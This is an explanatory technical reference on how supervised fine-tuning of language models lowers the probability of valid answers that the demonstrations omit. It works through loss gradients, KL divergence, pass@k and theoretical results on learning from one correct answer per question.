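# What supervised fine-tuning learns about valid answers that its demonstrations leave out

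## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on example answers to prompts. The pretrained model, or base model, has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of documents. It can continue almost any passage, but it often fails to do what a user asks. For SFT, developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer and adjust the model until those answers become probable. Each pair is a demonstration, and the person or model whose answers fill the dataset is the demonstrator. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) places SFT between pretraining and later training on human preferences. It also notes that SFT is closely related to behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions without trying out any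 of its own.

Most prompts have more than one good answer. If a prompt asks for a Python function that reverses a list `xs`, the body could correctly be `return xs[::-1]`, `return list(reversed(xs))`, or a loop that puts each element in front of the ones before it. `return xs.reverse()` looks just as natural but fails, because Python's `reverse` method changes the list in place and returns `None`. Suppose the dataset contains this prompt once, with the slice `xs[::-1]` as its answer. The `reversed` version and the loop are then valid alternatives, meaning that they are as acceptable as the demonstrated answer but absent from the dataset for that prompt. The demonstration doesn't distinguish them from the faulty version. Whether a model trained on it learns to treat them differently depends first on what the training objective measures.

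### From token probabilities to a loss

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or bits of punctuation from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3). At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

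Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters. The model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives each possible answer a probability, given the prompt.

If the slice answer has four tokens, the last marking its end, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, then the whole answer has a probability of about 0.41. All the other strings the model could produce, right or wrong, share the remaining 0.59.

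The SFT loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstrated tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of demonstrations. For the slice answer the four terms add up to about 0.89 in natural logarithms, and they would add up to zero if the model were certain of every token. Minimising this loss means choosing the parameters that make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which is why it also goes by the names of maximum likelihood and negative log-likelihood. This reference uses "likelihood fitting" for all of these.

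Pretraining and SFT use the same loss on different text, but SFT excludes the prompt from the loss. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt tokens a weight of zero and demonstrated tokens a weight of one. Implementations also differ in whether they average over tokens or over whole answers. This changes how much a long answer counts relative to a short one, but not which token the loss favours at any given position.

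That token is always the demonstrated one. The loss is also called cross-entropy, which compares the model's probabilities with a target distribution. In SFT the target is "one-hot", meaning that it gives probability one to the token in the dataset and zero to everything else in the vocabulary. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that this assumes each demonstrated token is the only correct continuation, when the same prompt may allow several lines of reasoning, phrasings or styles. Where the slice answer continues with `xs`, for example, the token `list` would have started an equally good program, but its target probability is zero.

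### Closeness to the demonstrator

There is a more generous way to describe the same objective. Imagine that the demonstrator, asked many times to reverse a list, writes the slice 70% of the time, the `reversed` version 20% and the loop 10%. Call this distribution $\mu(\cdot \mid x)$. With unlimited demonstrations from it, likelihood fitting would bring the model as close as possible to $\mu$ in forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

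$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{y} \mu(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

For each answer the demonstrator might write, the forward KL divergence takes the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability divided by the model's. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often the demonstrator writes that answer. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The expected SFT loss on a prompt equals this divergence plus the entropy of $\mu$, which measures how spread out the demonstrator's answers are. The entropy does not depend on the model, so, as Song and colleagues put it, the two objectives differ by a constant and have the same gradient. Over a whole dataset, the divergence is an average across prompts, weighted by how often each occurs.

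The direction of the comparison matters because the average runs over the demonstrator's answers, not the model's. If the demonstrator sometimes writes the loop and the model gives it zero probability, the divergence is infinite. An answer that the demonstrator never writes does not enter the sum, whether or not it works, and giving it probability increases the divergence only by taking probability away from answers the demonstrator does write. Zeng and colleagues describe the outcome of minimising forward KL as "mode covering", meaning that the model spreads its probability over everything the demonstrator does. Reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the formula, favours a model that reproduces some of the demonstrator's habits and drops others.

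Mode covering would help preserve valid alternatives if the dataset had many answers to each prompt, but it usually has only one draw per prompt from $\mu$. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the class of policies is flexible enough to allow any distribution over correct answers, the best-fitting policy reproduces the observed answer frequencies on each training prompt. If ten demonstrations of list reversal contain seven slices, two uses of `reversed` and one loop, the policy gives those answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the only demonstration is a slice, the policy gives the slice probability one. The same loss therefore pulls the model toward the demonstrator's full distribution in the limit of unlimited data, but toward a single string with the one demonstration per prompt that developers usually have.

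A real model ends up somewhere between the two, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and so cannot fit each one in isolation, and because training normally stops well short of the minimum. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) still describes the tendency to favor the few observed answers as a significant limitation of the loss on small datasets.

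### Three properties of a dataset

People who say that a dataset has good "coverage" may be referring to any of three separate properties. Prompt coverage is how much of the range of prompts the model receives in use is represented in the dataset. Answer coverage is how much of the set of valid answers to each prompt the dataset includes. Demonstration quality is how good the included answers are. A million prompts with one careless answer each would have high prompt coverage but low answer coverage and quality, while ten prompts with a hundred expert solutions each would have the reverse.

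*Aryabhata* (2025), for example, describes a model for the mathematics paper of India's engineering entrance examination. Its developers sampled four worked solutions to each question from an existing model and kept those whose final answer matched the known one, which left about 350,000 solutions to around 100,000 questions. Prompt coverage depends on how well those questions represent the examination. Answer coverage is about 3.5 solutions per question, which is more than usual, but the solutions all came from one model and may well resemble each other. The developers checked quality only by the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer despite a faulty step would have passed.

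The properties also interact in this example. If all four attempts at a question fail, the question contributes no demonstration, so a filter meant to raise quality removes the hardest prompts.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) reports that good prompts are harder to collect than good answers, so developers commonly reuse existing prompts and generate new answers to them. If that is right, low answer coverage is often a choice that developers could reverse with fairly little effort.

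Prompt coverage and answer coverage are properties of a dataset, and they are easy to confuse with other uses of "coverage" in this literature that describe a model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the word for the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality answers, and Song and colleagues use it for the share of questions that a model solves at least once in sixteen attempts.

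### Matching a distribution or giving one good answer

Whether missing answers matter depends on what the model is for. Some models are meant to reproduce the distribution of answers. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) fine-tunes a model to answer survey questions as tenants did, and recommends SFT for learning the mapping from survey prompts to observed answers. If a third of tenants in some group would turn down an offer, a simulation in which all of them accept is wrong, even if accepting is sensible.

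Someone who wants a list reversed doesn't care how often programmers use slices to do it. Joshi and colleagues argue that most question answering is similar. For example, an olympiad problem has many possible correct solutions, and any complete one earns full marks. They measure success by expected reward, where a reward is a score that doesn't depend on whether an answer matches a reference. To show how much this goal can differ from matching a particular demonstrator's distribution, they imagine infinitely many questions to which every answer is correct. Earning full reward then requires no data, but no finite number of demonstrations is enough to match the distribution.

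One model can also be better than another by one goal and worse by the other. In the made-up figures below, the demonstrator answers the list-reversal prompt as before, model A nearly always writes the `reversed` version, and model B writes the faulty program one time in ten and otherwise keeps the demonstrator's proportions.

| | Slice | `reversed` | Loop | Faulty | Correct | Forward KL from demonstrator |
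|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Model A | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0% | 100% | 2.89 |
| Model B | 63% | 18% | 9% | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

By the SFT objective model B is far better. A user who wants working code should choose model A.

Some uses, however, call for more than one good answer. A person asking for story ideas wants several good ones, though not necessarily in the proportions the demonstrator would give them. Klypa and Cherednichenko add that varied output helps the model explore during later training and gives users a wider range of perspectives.

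The two goals call for different training signals. Demonstrations and likelihood fitting suit the first. The second needs some way to credit an answer that nobody demonstrated, and reinforcement learning (RL) from a reward provides one. The model samples its own answers, a checker or another scorer rates them, and training raises the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} \rho(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

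where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, for instance 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The loop now earns as much as the slice, provided that the model produces it in the first place. Expected reward does not favour keeping both, however, and model A's score is already perfect.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. Zeng and colleagues give the exact optimum for the common form of this penalty. Any two answers with equal reward have the same ratio of probabilities at that optimum as in the reference model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar result for a forward KL penalty. Both results are for the ideal solution, which a training run with finite samples may not reach.

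Song and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, suitable forms of RL amount to likelihood fitting on the model's own successful answers. SFT also fits likelihoods, so these forms of RL differ from it mainly in where the answers come from and what selects them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a judge preferred one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, after dividing each probability by the one a reference model gives the same answer. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Unlike demonstrations, DPO data include answers marked as worse, although the judge may have rejected an answer only because they preferred slices to loops.

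### Sampling temperature and pass@k

The variety of a model's answers also depends on the sampling temperature, $\tau$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below one concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and values above one flatten the distribution. If we treat the choice among the three list-reversal programs as a single sampling step, a temperature of 0.5 changes their probabilities from 70, 20 and 10% to roughly 91, 7 and 2%. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that higher temperatures consistently increased the variety among repeated answers to the same prompt, but the increase was notably smaller when the prompt used a full chat template. Comparisons of variety before and after fine-tuning therefore mean little unless the temperature and prompt format are the same.

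The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers do not know $p$, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that plugging in the observed success rate gives values that are too low on average. The estimator that Chen and colleagues proposed there, now the standard one, instead draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

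$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those samples includes a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 20, it puts pass@10 at 0.76, where the plug-in formula gives 0.65.

Researchers often read pass@k at large $k$ as a sign of variety, and this is partly right across a set of problems. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@10 of 0.5. A model that solves each of them half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is above 0.99. Within a single problem, however, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. Ten copies of the slice score the same as a mixture of slices, loops and calls to `reversed`.

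## What happens to a valid answer that the dataset leaves out?

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so the other answers together lose whatever the demonstrated answer gains. The gradient of the loss determines how this decrease is divided among them.

### The gradient

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

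$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For now, let the options be complete answers, each with its own logit $z_j$. If answer $a$ is the demonstrated one, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \pi_a = -z_a + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The term $-z_a$ contributes $-1$ to the derivative with respect to $z_a$ and nothing to the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $\pi_j$ to the derivative with respect to every $z_j$. Adding the two gives

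$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \pi_j - 1 & \text{if } j = a \\ \pi_j & \text{if } j \neq a \end{cases}$$

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ raises the demonstrated answer's logit by $\eta(1-\pi_a)$ and lowers the logit of every other answer $j$ by $\eta\pi_j$. The formula doesn't depend on whether answer $j$ is correct. If the model gives the same probability to `return list(reversed(xs))`, which works, and to `return xs.reverse()`, which doesn't, a demonstration of the slice lowers both logits by the same amount.

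The same formula holds for next-token probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe it as the difference between the model's prediction and the one-hot target. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the same loss, as used in pretraining, as a form of RL in which the demonstrated token gets a positive reward and every other token gets zero. The other tokens lose probability only because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one.

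### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three valid answers, A, B and C, and one wrong answer, W. Their logits are independent, and A is the demonstration. One step of size 1 has these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid, demonstrated) | 0.400 | +0.6 | 0.605 |
| B (valid) | 0.300 | −0.3 | 0.184 |
| C (valid) | 0.200 | −0.2 | 0.136 |
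| W (wrong) | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.075 |

The total probability of a valid answer rises from 0.90 to 0.925, so by that measure the model has improved. But B was 3 times as likely as W before the step and is only about 2.5 times as likely after it. The downward push on an undemonstrated answer is proportional to its current probability, so the better the model's opinion of B, the harder the push. For any two undemonstrated answers $i$ and $j$, one step changes their ratio as follows:

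$$\frac{\pi_i'}{\pi_j'} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}\, e^{-\eta(\pi_i - \pi_j)}$$

Training on A always makes the likelier of B and W less likely relative to the other. As further training drives A's probability towards 1, B's lead over W keeps shrinking. When A's probability reaches 0.99, B is only about 1.4 times as likely as W, and in the limit the two are equally likely. The model's answers to this prompt then no longer reflect anything it learned in pretraining about the difference between B and W.

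Total valid probability is also not guaranteed to rise at every step. If the demonstrated answer starts out very unlikely, most of the downward push falls on valid answers that the model already favoured. Suppose the demonstrated answer A starts at 0.01, the other valid answers B and C at 0.69 and 0.20, and the wrong answer W at 0.10. After one step of size 1, A rises only to about 0.04 and B falls to 0.55, while W rises to 0.14. The model is now more likely to be wrong, although enough further steps would reverse this.

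Some demonstrations are very unlikely under the model being trained. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the question is whether a driver in New York needs insurance to register a car. The reference answer was "Yes" and one short sentence about state law. Mistral-7B-Instruct also answered "Yes" and gave the same information in different words. It assigned its own answer a log-probability of −2.4, or about 9%, and the reference −109.9. SFT on the reference would have to move probability from one good answer to another that the model would practically never have written.

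All of this assumes that each answer has its own logit. In a real model the answers share parameters, and Ren and Sutherland's analysis implies that training on one answer can also slightly raise the probability of similar ones.

### Missing by chance and missing by habit

A dataset can leave out a valid answer because the demonstrator never gives it, or because the demonstrator sometimes gives it but didn't during data collection. The gradient on a single demonstration is the same in both cases, but more data helps only in the second.

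Suppose a prompt appears $n$ times in the dataset, and $n_j$ of its demonstrations use answer $j$. The average gradient on that answer's logit is $\pi_j - n_j/n$. This gradient is zero when the model matches the demonstrated frequencies, as in Joshi and colleagues' result. So if $n$ is large enough, the model gives an answer that the demonstrator sometimes uses about as often as the demonstrator does.

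When $n$ is small, the answer may not appear at all. If a demonstrator uses ten answers equally often, the probability that a given one is missing is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, after 10 demonstrations and about 0.04 after 30. For an answer that the demonstrator gives 1% of the time, the probability is still 0.74 after 30 demonstrations and falls below 0.05 only after about 300. Datasets usually show each prompt only once, so nine of the ten equally common answers would be missing.

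If the demonstrator never gives the answer, $n_j$ is zero for every $n$. A programmer who learned Python from a style guide that recommends slices may never write the loop, even in a million solutions. Training on more demonstrations from the same programmer makes the loop even less likely, since each one lowers its probability and the model can fit them more closely. Only a different demonstrator, or a signal that doesn't come from demonstrations, can help.

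A learner can't easily tell these cases apart. A demonstrator who writes a loop a tenth of the time could easily produce ten demonstrations without one. Three hundred without a loop are strong evidence that the demonstrator avoids loops, but the learner still can't tell whether that is because loops fail or because the demonstrator dislikes them.

### Where long answers part

A language model assigns logits to individual tokens rather than complete answers, so fine-tuning directly penalizes a different answer mostly where it departs from the demonstration.

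The slice and the `reversed` version first differ right after `return`, where training on a demonstration of the slice lowers the probability of `list`. The demonstration doesn't contain `list`, so training on it has no direct effect on what the model writes after `list`. If the probability of `list` falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the probability of finishing correctly from there stays at 0.9, the probability of the whole program falls from 0.27 to 0.09. The model then rarely starts the `reversed` version, but can still finish it correctly when it does.

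Fine-tuning can favour a wrong answer over a valid one that uses a different method, because the wrong answer may match the demonstration for more tokens before it differs. The faulty `return xs.reverse()` shares `xs` with the slice and differs only at the next token. Suppose the model gives `xs` and `list` 0.5 each after `return`, and after `xs` it continues with the slice 90% of the time and with `.reverse()` 10% of the time. Assume also that the remaining tokens are certain and the logits at the two positions are independent. One step of size 1 on the slice then cuts the valid `reversed` program from 50% to about 27%, while the faulty program rises from 5% to about 6%, because it gains more from the higher probability of `xs` than it loses at the next token. After three more steps, the faulty program is back to about 5%, but the `reversed` program has fallen to about 10%.

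In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how many positions in a correct answer allow an alternative. They took five models' correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. They replaced each token in turn with the model's second choice, and separately with its third choice, and let the model complete the solution each time. They counted a token as critical if both replacements led to a wrong final answer. Only 6.7 to 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. At every other position, at least one replacement still led to the right answer. Numbers made up more than half of the critical tokens in each of the three models whose tokens they classified.

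Standard SFT still pushes the model towards certainty at all of these positions. Many replacements only change the wording, such as "determine" for "calculate", so fewer than nine tokens in ten are choices between methods. The test also checked only the final answer, not the reasoning leading to it.

In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for positions where a model splits its probability almost evenly among a few tokens. In one solution to an interest-rate problem, the model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a one-third probability each of being the next word after "Now,". Any of the three could begin a sensible next step. But the researchers also found even splits among the ten digits in dates and ID numbers, where the context doesn't determine which digit comes next. An even split therefore shows that the model is unsure, but only sometimes means that it has several valid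 options.

To see what SFT does to such options, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. They then took each base model's own solutions to 300 competition mathematics problems and listed every alternative token to which it had given a probability of at least 5%. After ordinary SFT, between 3.7% and 13.3% of these alternatives had a probability below 0.1%. Most alternatives stayed above that threshold, but a token's probability had to fall at least fifty-fold to cross it. Some of the lost tokens may also have led to wrong answers, since the study selected alternatives by the probability the base model gave them.

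### The objection in 2020

Two papers from 2020 described versions of this problem before SFT on instructions became standard practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They objected that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. If the model gives the demonstrated word a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is about 0.69, whether the other half of the probability is on a synonym or on something false.

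Stiennon and colleagues gave this objection as one of several reasons to train on human comparisons between summaries, using RL with a learned reward. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The result supports their method more directly than it supports the objection. The comparisons added new information about quality, and the researchers also blamed likelihood fitting for imitating poor demonstrations, which is a different fault. Longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage over supervised learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) repeats the objection almost unchanged, with "major and minor errors" in place of important and unimportant ones.

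Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) studied puzzles that can have several correct solutions in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*. Researchers in program synthesis already knew the problem as "program aliasing", where many programs satisfy one specification. Nandwani and colleagues defined one-of-many learning as producing *any* correct solution to an input, given training inputs that each come with some or all of their correct solutions. An existing neural Sudoku solver, trained on puzzles with a single solution, solved 96% of such puzzles but fewer than 25% of puzzles with several solutions.

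Training a network to minimise the sum of the losses on several known solutions can teach it to blend them. For example, if 01 and 10 are both correct two-bit outputs, a network that predicts the bits independently minimises the summed loss by giving 0 and 1 equal probability in each position. Half of its samples are then 00 or 11, which are both wrong.

To fix this, they trained on only one known solution at a time, chosen based on the network's own prediction. The simplest version, MinLoss, picks the solution with the lowest current loss, so a network that already favours one correct solution isn't penalised for missing the others. This greedy method can keep selecting a solution that suits one puzzle but makes a general rule harder to learn. To avoid this, a second version, SelectR, uses RL to train another network to choose the solution, with a higher reward the more closely the chosen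 solution agrees with the main network's prediction.

They tested these methods on N-Queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs) and Sudoku. These are the average percentages of multi-solution test puzzles solved:

| Training method | N-Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses on all known solutions | 55.3 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
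| One arbitrary solution per puzzle | 61.1 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 66.9 | 19.1 | 66.4 |
| MinLoss | 77.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| SelectR | 79.7 | 71.6 | 81.7 |

Training on one arbitrary solution per puzzle most closely matches SFT with one demonstration per prompt. It did worse than training only on puzzles with exactly one solution, by more than 50 points on Sudoku.

We should not expect gaps this large in language models. The networks here fill in all the cells of a puzzle at once and independently, which causes the blending. A language model writes one token at a time, so after writing 0 it can give 1 a high probability as the next token. Nandwani and colleagues noted this difference and left such models out of their study.

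MinLoss also needs several solutions to choose from, though not all of them. The Sudoku training set held at most five per puzzle, while puzzles with several solutions had 13.8 on average. With only one demonstration per prompt, MinLoss reduces to ordinary SFT. Gupta and colleagues later adapted the idea to language models by taking the second solution from the model itself.

### When one good answer is enough

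Someone who needs only one good answer might object that none of this matters much, because the model in the worked example ends up giving A almost every time, and A is correct.

I think the reply is right under fairly specific conditions.

The demonstration has to be correct, the user has to take a single answer, and the model has to be able to apply the demonstrated method to new prompts. The last condition can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose the demonstrations use clever constructions to solve geometry problems, but the model can't find such constructions itself and used to solve these problems reliably with coordinates. If training shifts it towards constructions, it will solve fewer problems correctly.

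The reply also fails when someone samples repeatedly and keeps any answer that passes a check. If two methods each solve 70% of problems and fail independently, a model that always uses the same method solves 70% however many samples it gets, while a model that picks between them at random for each sample solves about 91% within ten samples.

Wang and colleagues measured a mild case of this. After SFT on UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B solved 38.7% of a set of competition problems on a single try, up from 34.6% for the base model, but the share it solved at least once in 16 tries fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.2%. The base model had a different prompt format, so the comparison is not exact. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since SFT on worked mathematical solutions raised both figures.

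Later RL depends on variety for a similar reason, because it can only reward answers that the model samples. If training samples eight answers to a prompt, a method with a probability of 0.2 appears at least once 83% of the time. A method with a probability of 0.001 appears less than 1% of the time, so RL can rarely reward it.

In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) tested whether more variety before RL leads to better results after it. They compared ordinary SFT with a version that discourages certainty at positions where the model has several likely tokens. Before RL, the more varied version of Llama-3.2-3B averaged 22.0% on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 22.3% for ordinary SFT. After the same RL, it led by 37.7% to 35.7%. A larger Qwen model showed the same reversal with a smaller gap. But GEM, another method that increases variety, finished below ordinary SFT on both models. Variety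 seems to help later RL only if increasing it doesn't lower accuracy too much.

Contested questions raise a different problem. Suppose people ask a model whether their town should close its centre to cars, and the demonstrations for such questions all give a well-argued yes. Each person receives a reasonable answer, so grading one answer at a time reveals no problem. But thousands of people receive the same side of a dispute, and the case against closure becomes rare for the same reason that the loop did. The demonstrator may not have intended to settle the question, and may have written a yes only because the form had room for one answer.

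## Is one correct answer per question enough to learn to answer correctly?

On a single prompt, the SFT gradient lowers the probability of a valid alternative just as it lowers that of a mistake. But a dataset contains many prompts, and what makes an answer correct on one often applies to others. Joshi and colleagues study how well a learner can do using only this shared structure, and whether likelihood fitting is a good way to use it.

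### The model and its two possible assumptions

In their model, questions come at random from a fixed distribution $\rho$. A hidden reward $r_\star(x,y)$ is 1 if $y$ is a correct answer to question $x$ and 0 if it isn't. "Correct" means earning full marks, so a true but incomplete proof gets 0. For each of $m$ training questions, the learner sees one correct answer, which the demonstrator may choose in any way. The learner never sees a score, a wrong answer or a second correct answer. The model also treats a whole answer as one choice instead of a series of tokens. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with a low error, $\text{err}(\pi)$, which is the probability that it answers a new question wrongly, or one minus its expected reward.

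Old questions can't help with a new one unless something connects them. One possible connection is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small collection of policies $\Pi$. Another is that the hidden reward belongs to a known, small collection of rewards $\mathcal{R}$, and the demonstrator can be anyone who answers correctly. For mathematics homework, a reward class only has to describe what makes a solution correct, whereas a policy class has to describe how particular students write their solutions.

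These classes can differ enormously in size. Suppose we already know which three programs are correct for each of 100 prompts. The reward class then has one member. But a demonstrator could use any one, any two or all three of the programs on each prompt, which makes seven options per prompt. Even if they always choose evenly among the programs they use, there are $7^{100}$ possible policies, or about $3 \times 10^{84}$.

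In the other direction, a small policy class always gives a small reward class. Each policy in $\Pi$ defines a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives, so there are at most $|\Pi|$ of these rewards. If the demonstrator is always correct, the reward defined by its policy accepts only correct answers. So any method that works for small reward classes also works for small policy classes, at least when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. This is why Joshi and colleagues describe the reward assumption as strictly weaker.

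### Why likelihood fitting works with a small policy class

If the policy class is small, likelihood fitting succeeds. The result follows Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who analysed imitation learning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. In the version that Joshi and colleagues prove, the demonstrator's policy is in $\Pi$ and is always correct. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in $\Pi$ that maximises the likelihood of the $m$ demonstrations then satisfies

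$$\text{err}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees an error below 1% after about 10,500 demonstrations. A trillion candidates would raise the number only to about 18,800, because it grows logarithmically with the number of candidates.

The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's policy $\mu$ and another policy $\pi$:

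$$D^2 = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \left(\sqrt{\mu(y \mid x)} - \sqrt{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

A demonstrator who is always correct gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. Each wrong answer $y$ therefore contributes $(0 - \sqrt{\pi(y \mid x)})^2 = \pi(y \mid x)$ to the inner sum, the same amount it contributes to the error. So the error of $\pi$ is at most $D^2$, and it is enough to show that likelihood fitting finds a policy close to the demonstrator's.

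To see why it does, we can divide the probability that a policy gives a demonstration by the probability that the demonstrator gives it. If the policy is at squared distance $D^2$ from the demonstrator's, the square root of this ratio is $1 - D^2/2$ on average. For $m$ independent demonstrations, the product of these square roots averages $(1-D^2/2)^m$, which is at most $e^{-mD^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the chance that the policy fits the data at least as well as the demonstrator's policy. There are at most $|\Pi|$ policies at least this far away, so the chance that any of them fits as well is at most $|\Pi|e^{-mD^2/2}$. This bound equals $\delta$ when $D^2 = 2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$. The published constant is larger because it comes from a more general result.

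In this argument, the learner answers correctly by copying the demonstrator, including how often they use slices rather than loops. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that a small class can describe such habits. That assumption is less plausible when a dataset pools the work of many annotators, each with their own style.

### Two ways for likelihood fitting to fail

If we assume only that the reward class $\mathcal{R}$ is small, likelihood fitting still needs a set of policies to choose from. The most inclusive choice is to allow every policy that is always correct according to at least one reward in $\mathcal{R}$. Theorem 1 of Joshi and colleagues shows that likelihood fitting over this set can fail even with only two rewards and two answers.

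Suppose every question asks for a program that modifies a list. Answer 0 returns a new list, and answer 1 changes the original. A strict reward accepts only answer 0, and a lenient reward accepts both. The strict reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always shows answer 0.

One policy answers 0 to every question in the dataset and 1 to every other question. It is in the policy class because the lenient reward accepts all its answers. It gives each demonstration a probability of one, so no policy has a higher likelihood. With 100,000 equally likely questions and 1,000 demonstrations, it is right at most 1% of the time. For any number of demonstrations, a large enough pool of questions makes its accuracy as low as we like.

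But the policy that always answers 0 also gives each demonstration a probability of one, and it is always right. The theorem shows only that at least one likelihood maximiser fails. Which maximiser a real training run would find depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the starting point, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Narrowing the policy class to one policy per reward removes the tie. Each policy chooses evenly among all the answers its reward accepts. Theorem 2 shows that likelihood fitting over this class can still fail, even with a unique maximiser.

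The construction needs only one question. Reward $r_1$ accepts $s$ answers, which are $y^\star$ and $a_1, \dots, a_{s-1}$. Reward $r_2$ accepts $s+1$ answers, which are $y^\star$ and $b_1, \dots, b_s$. The true reward is $r_2$, and the demonstrator always gives $y^\star$, the only answer that both rewards accept. After $m$ demonstrations, the two policies have these likelihoods:

$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^m \text{ for } r_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{1}{s+1}\right)^m \text{ for } r_2$$

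Maximum likelihood always selects the policy for $r_1$, because it spreads its probability over one fewer answer than the policy for the true reward. Only one of its $s$ answers is correct, so with $s = 100$ it is right 1% of the time. More data widens the gap in likelihood, and 1,000 demonstrations are about 21,000 times as likely under this wrong policy as under the policy for the true reward.

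The positive result doesn't apply here because the demonstrator isn't in the policy class. The demonstrator always gives the same answer, while every policy in the class spreads its probability evenly. An ordinary language model has no such restriction. If we trained one on $y^\star$ over and over, it would learn to give $y^\star$, which is correct. So Theorem 2 is a problem for a very rigid policy class and Theorem 1 for a very flexible one, and a language model resembles neither very closely. The theorems show that a small reward class doesn't guarantee that likelihood fitting will succeed over these two natural policy classes, but they don't rule out that it would work for some other class.

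With enough demonstrations, a policy fitted over the narrow class still gives some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ on nearly every question, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of answers that any reward accepts for one question. In the example with $s = 100$, a user who could check answers would find a correct one within 100 samples about 63% of the time. For an essay, the guarantee is very weak because $\kappa$ grows exponentially with length.

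### A learner that hedges between rewards

In the example with two rewards, a cautious learner can answer 0, which is correct under both the strict and the lenient reward, so it doesn't need to find out which one is true. Joshi and colleagues turn this approach into a general method.

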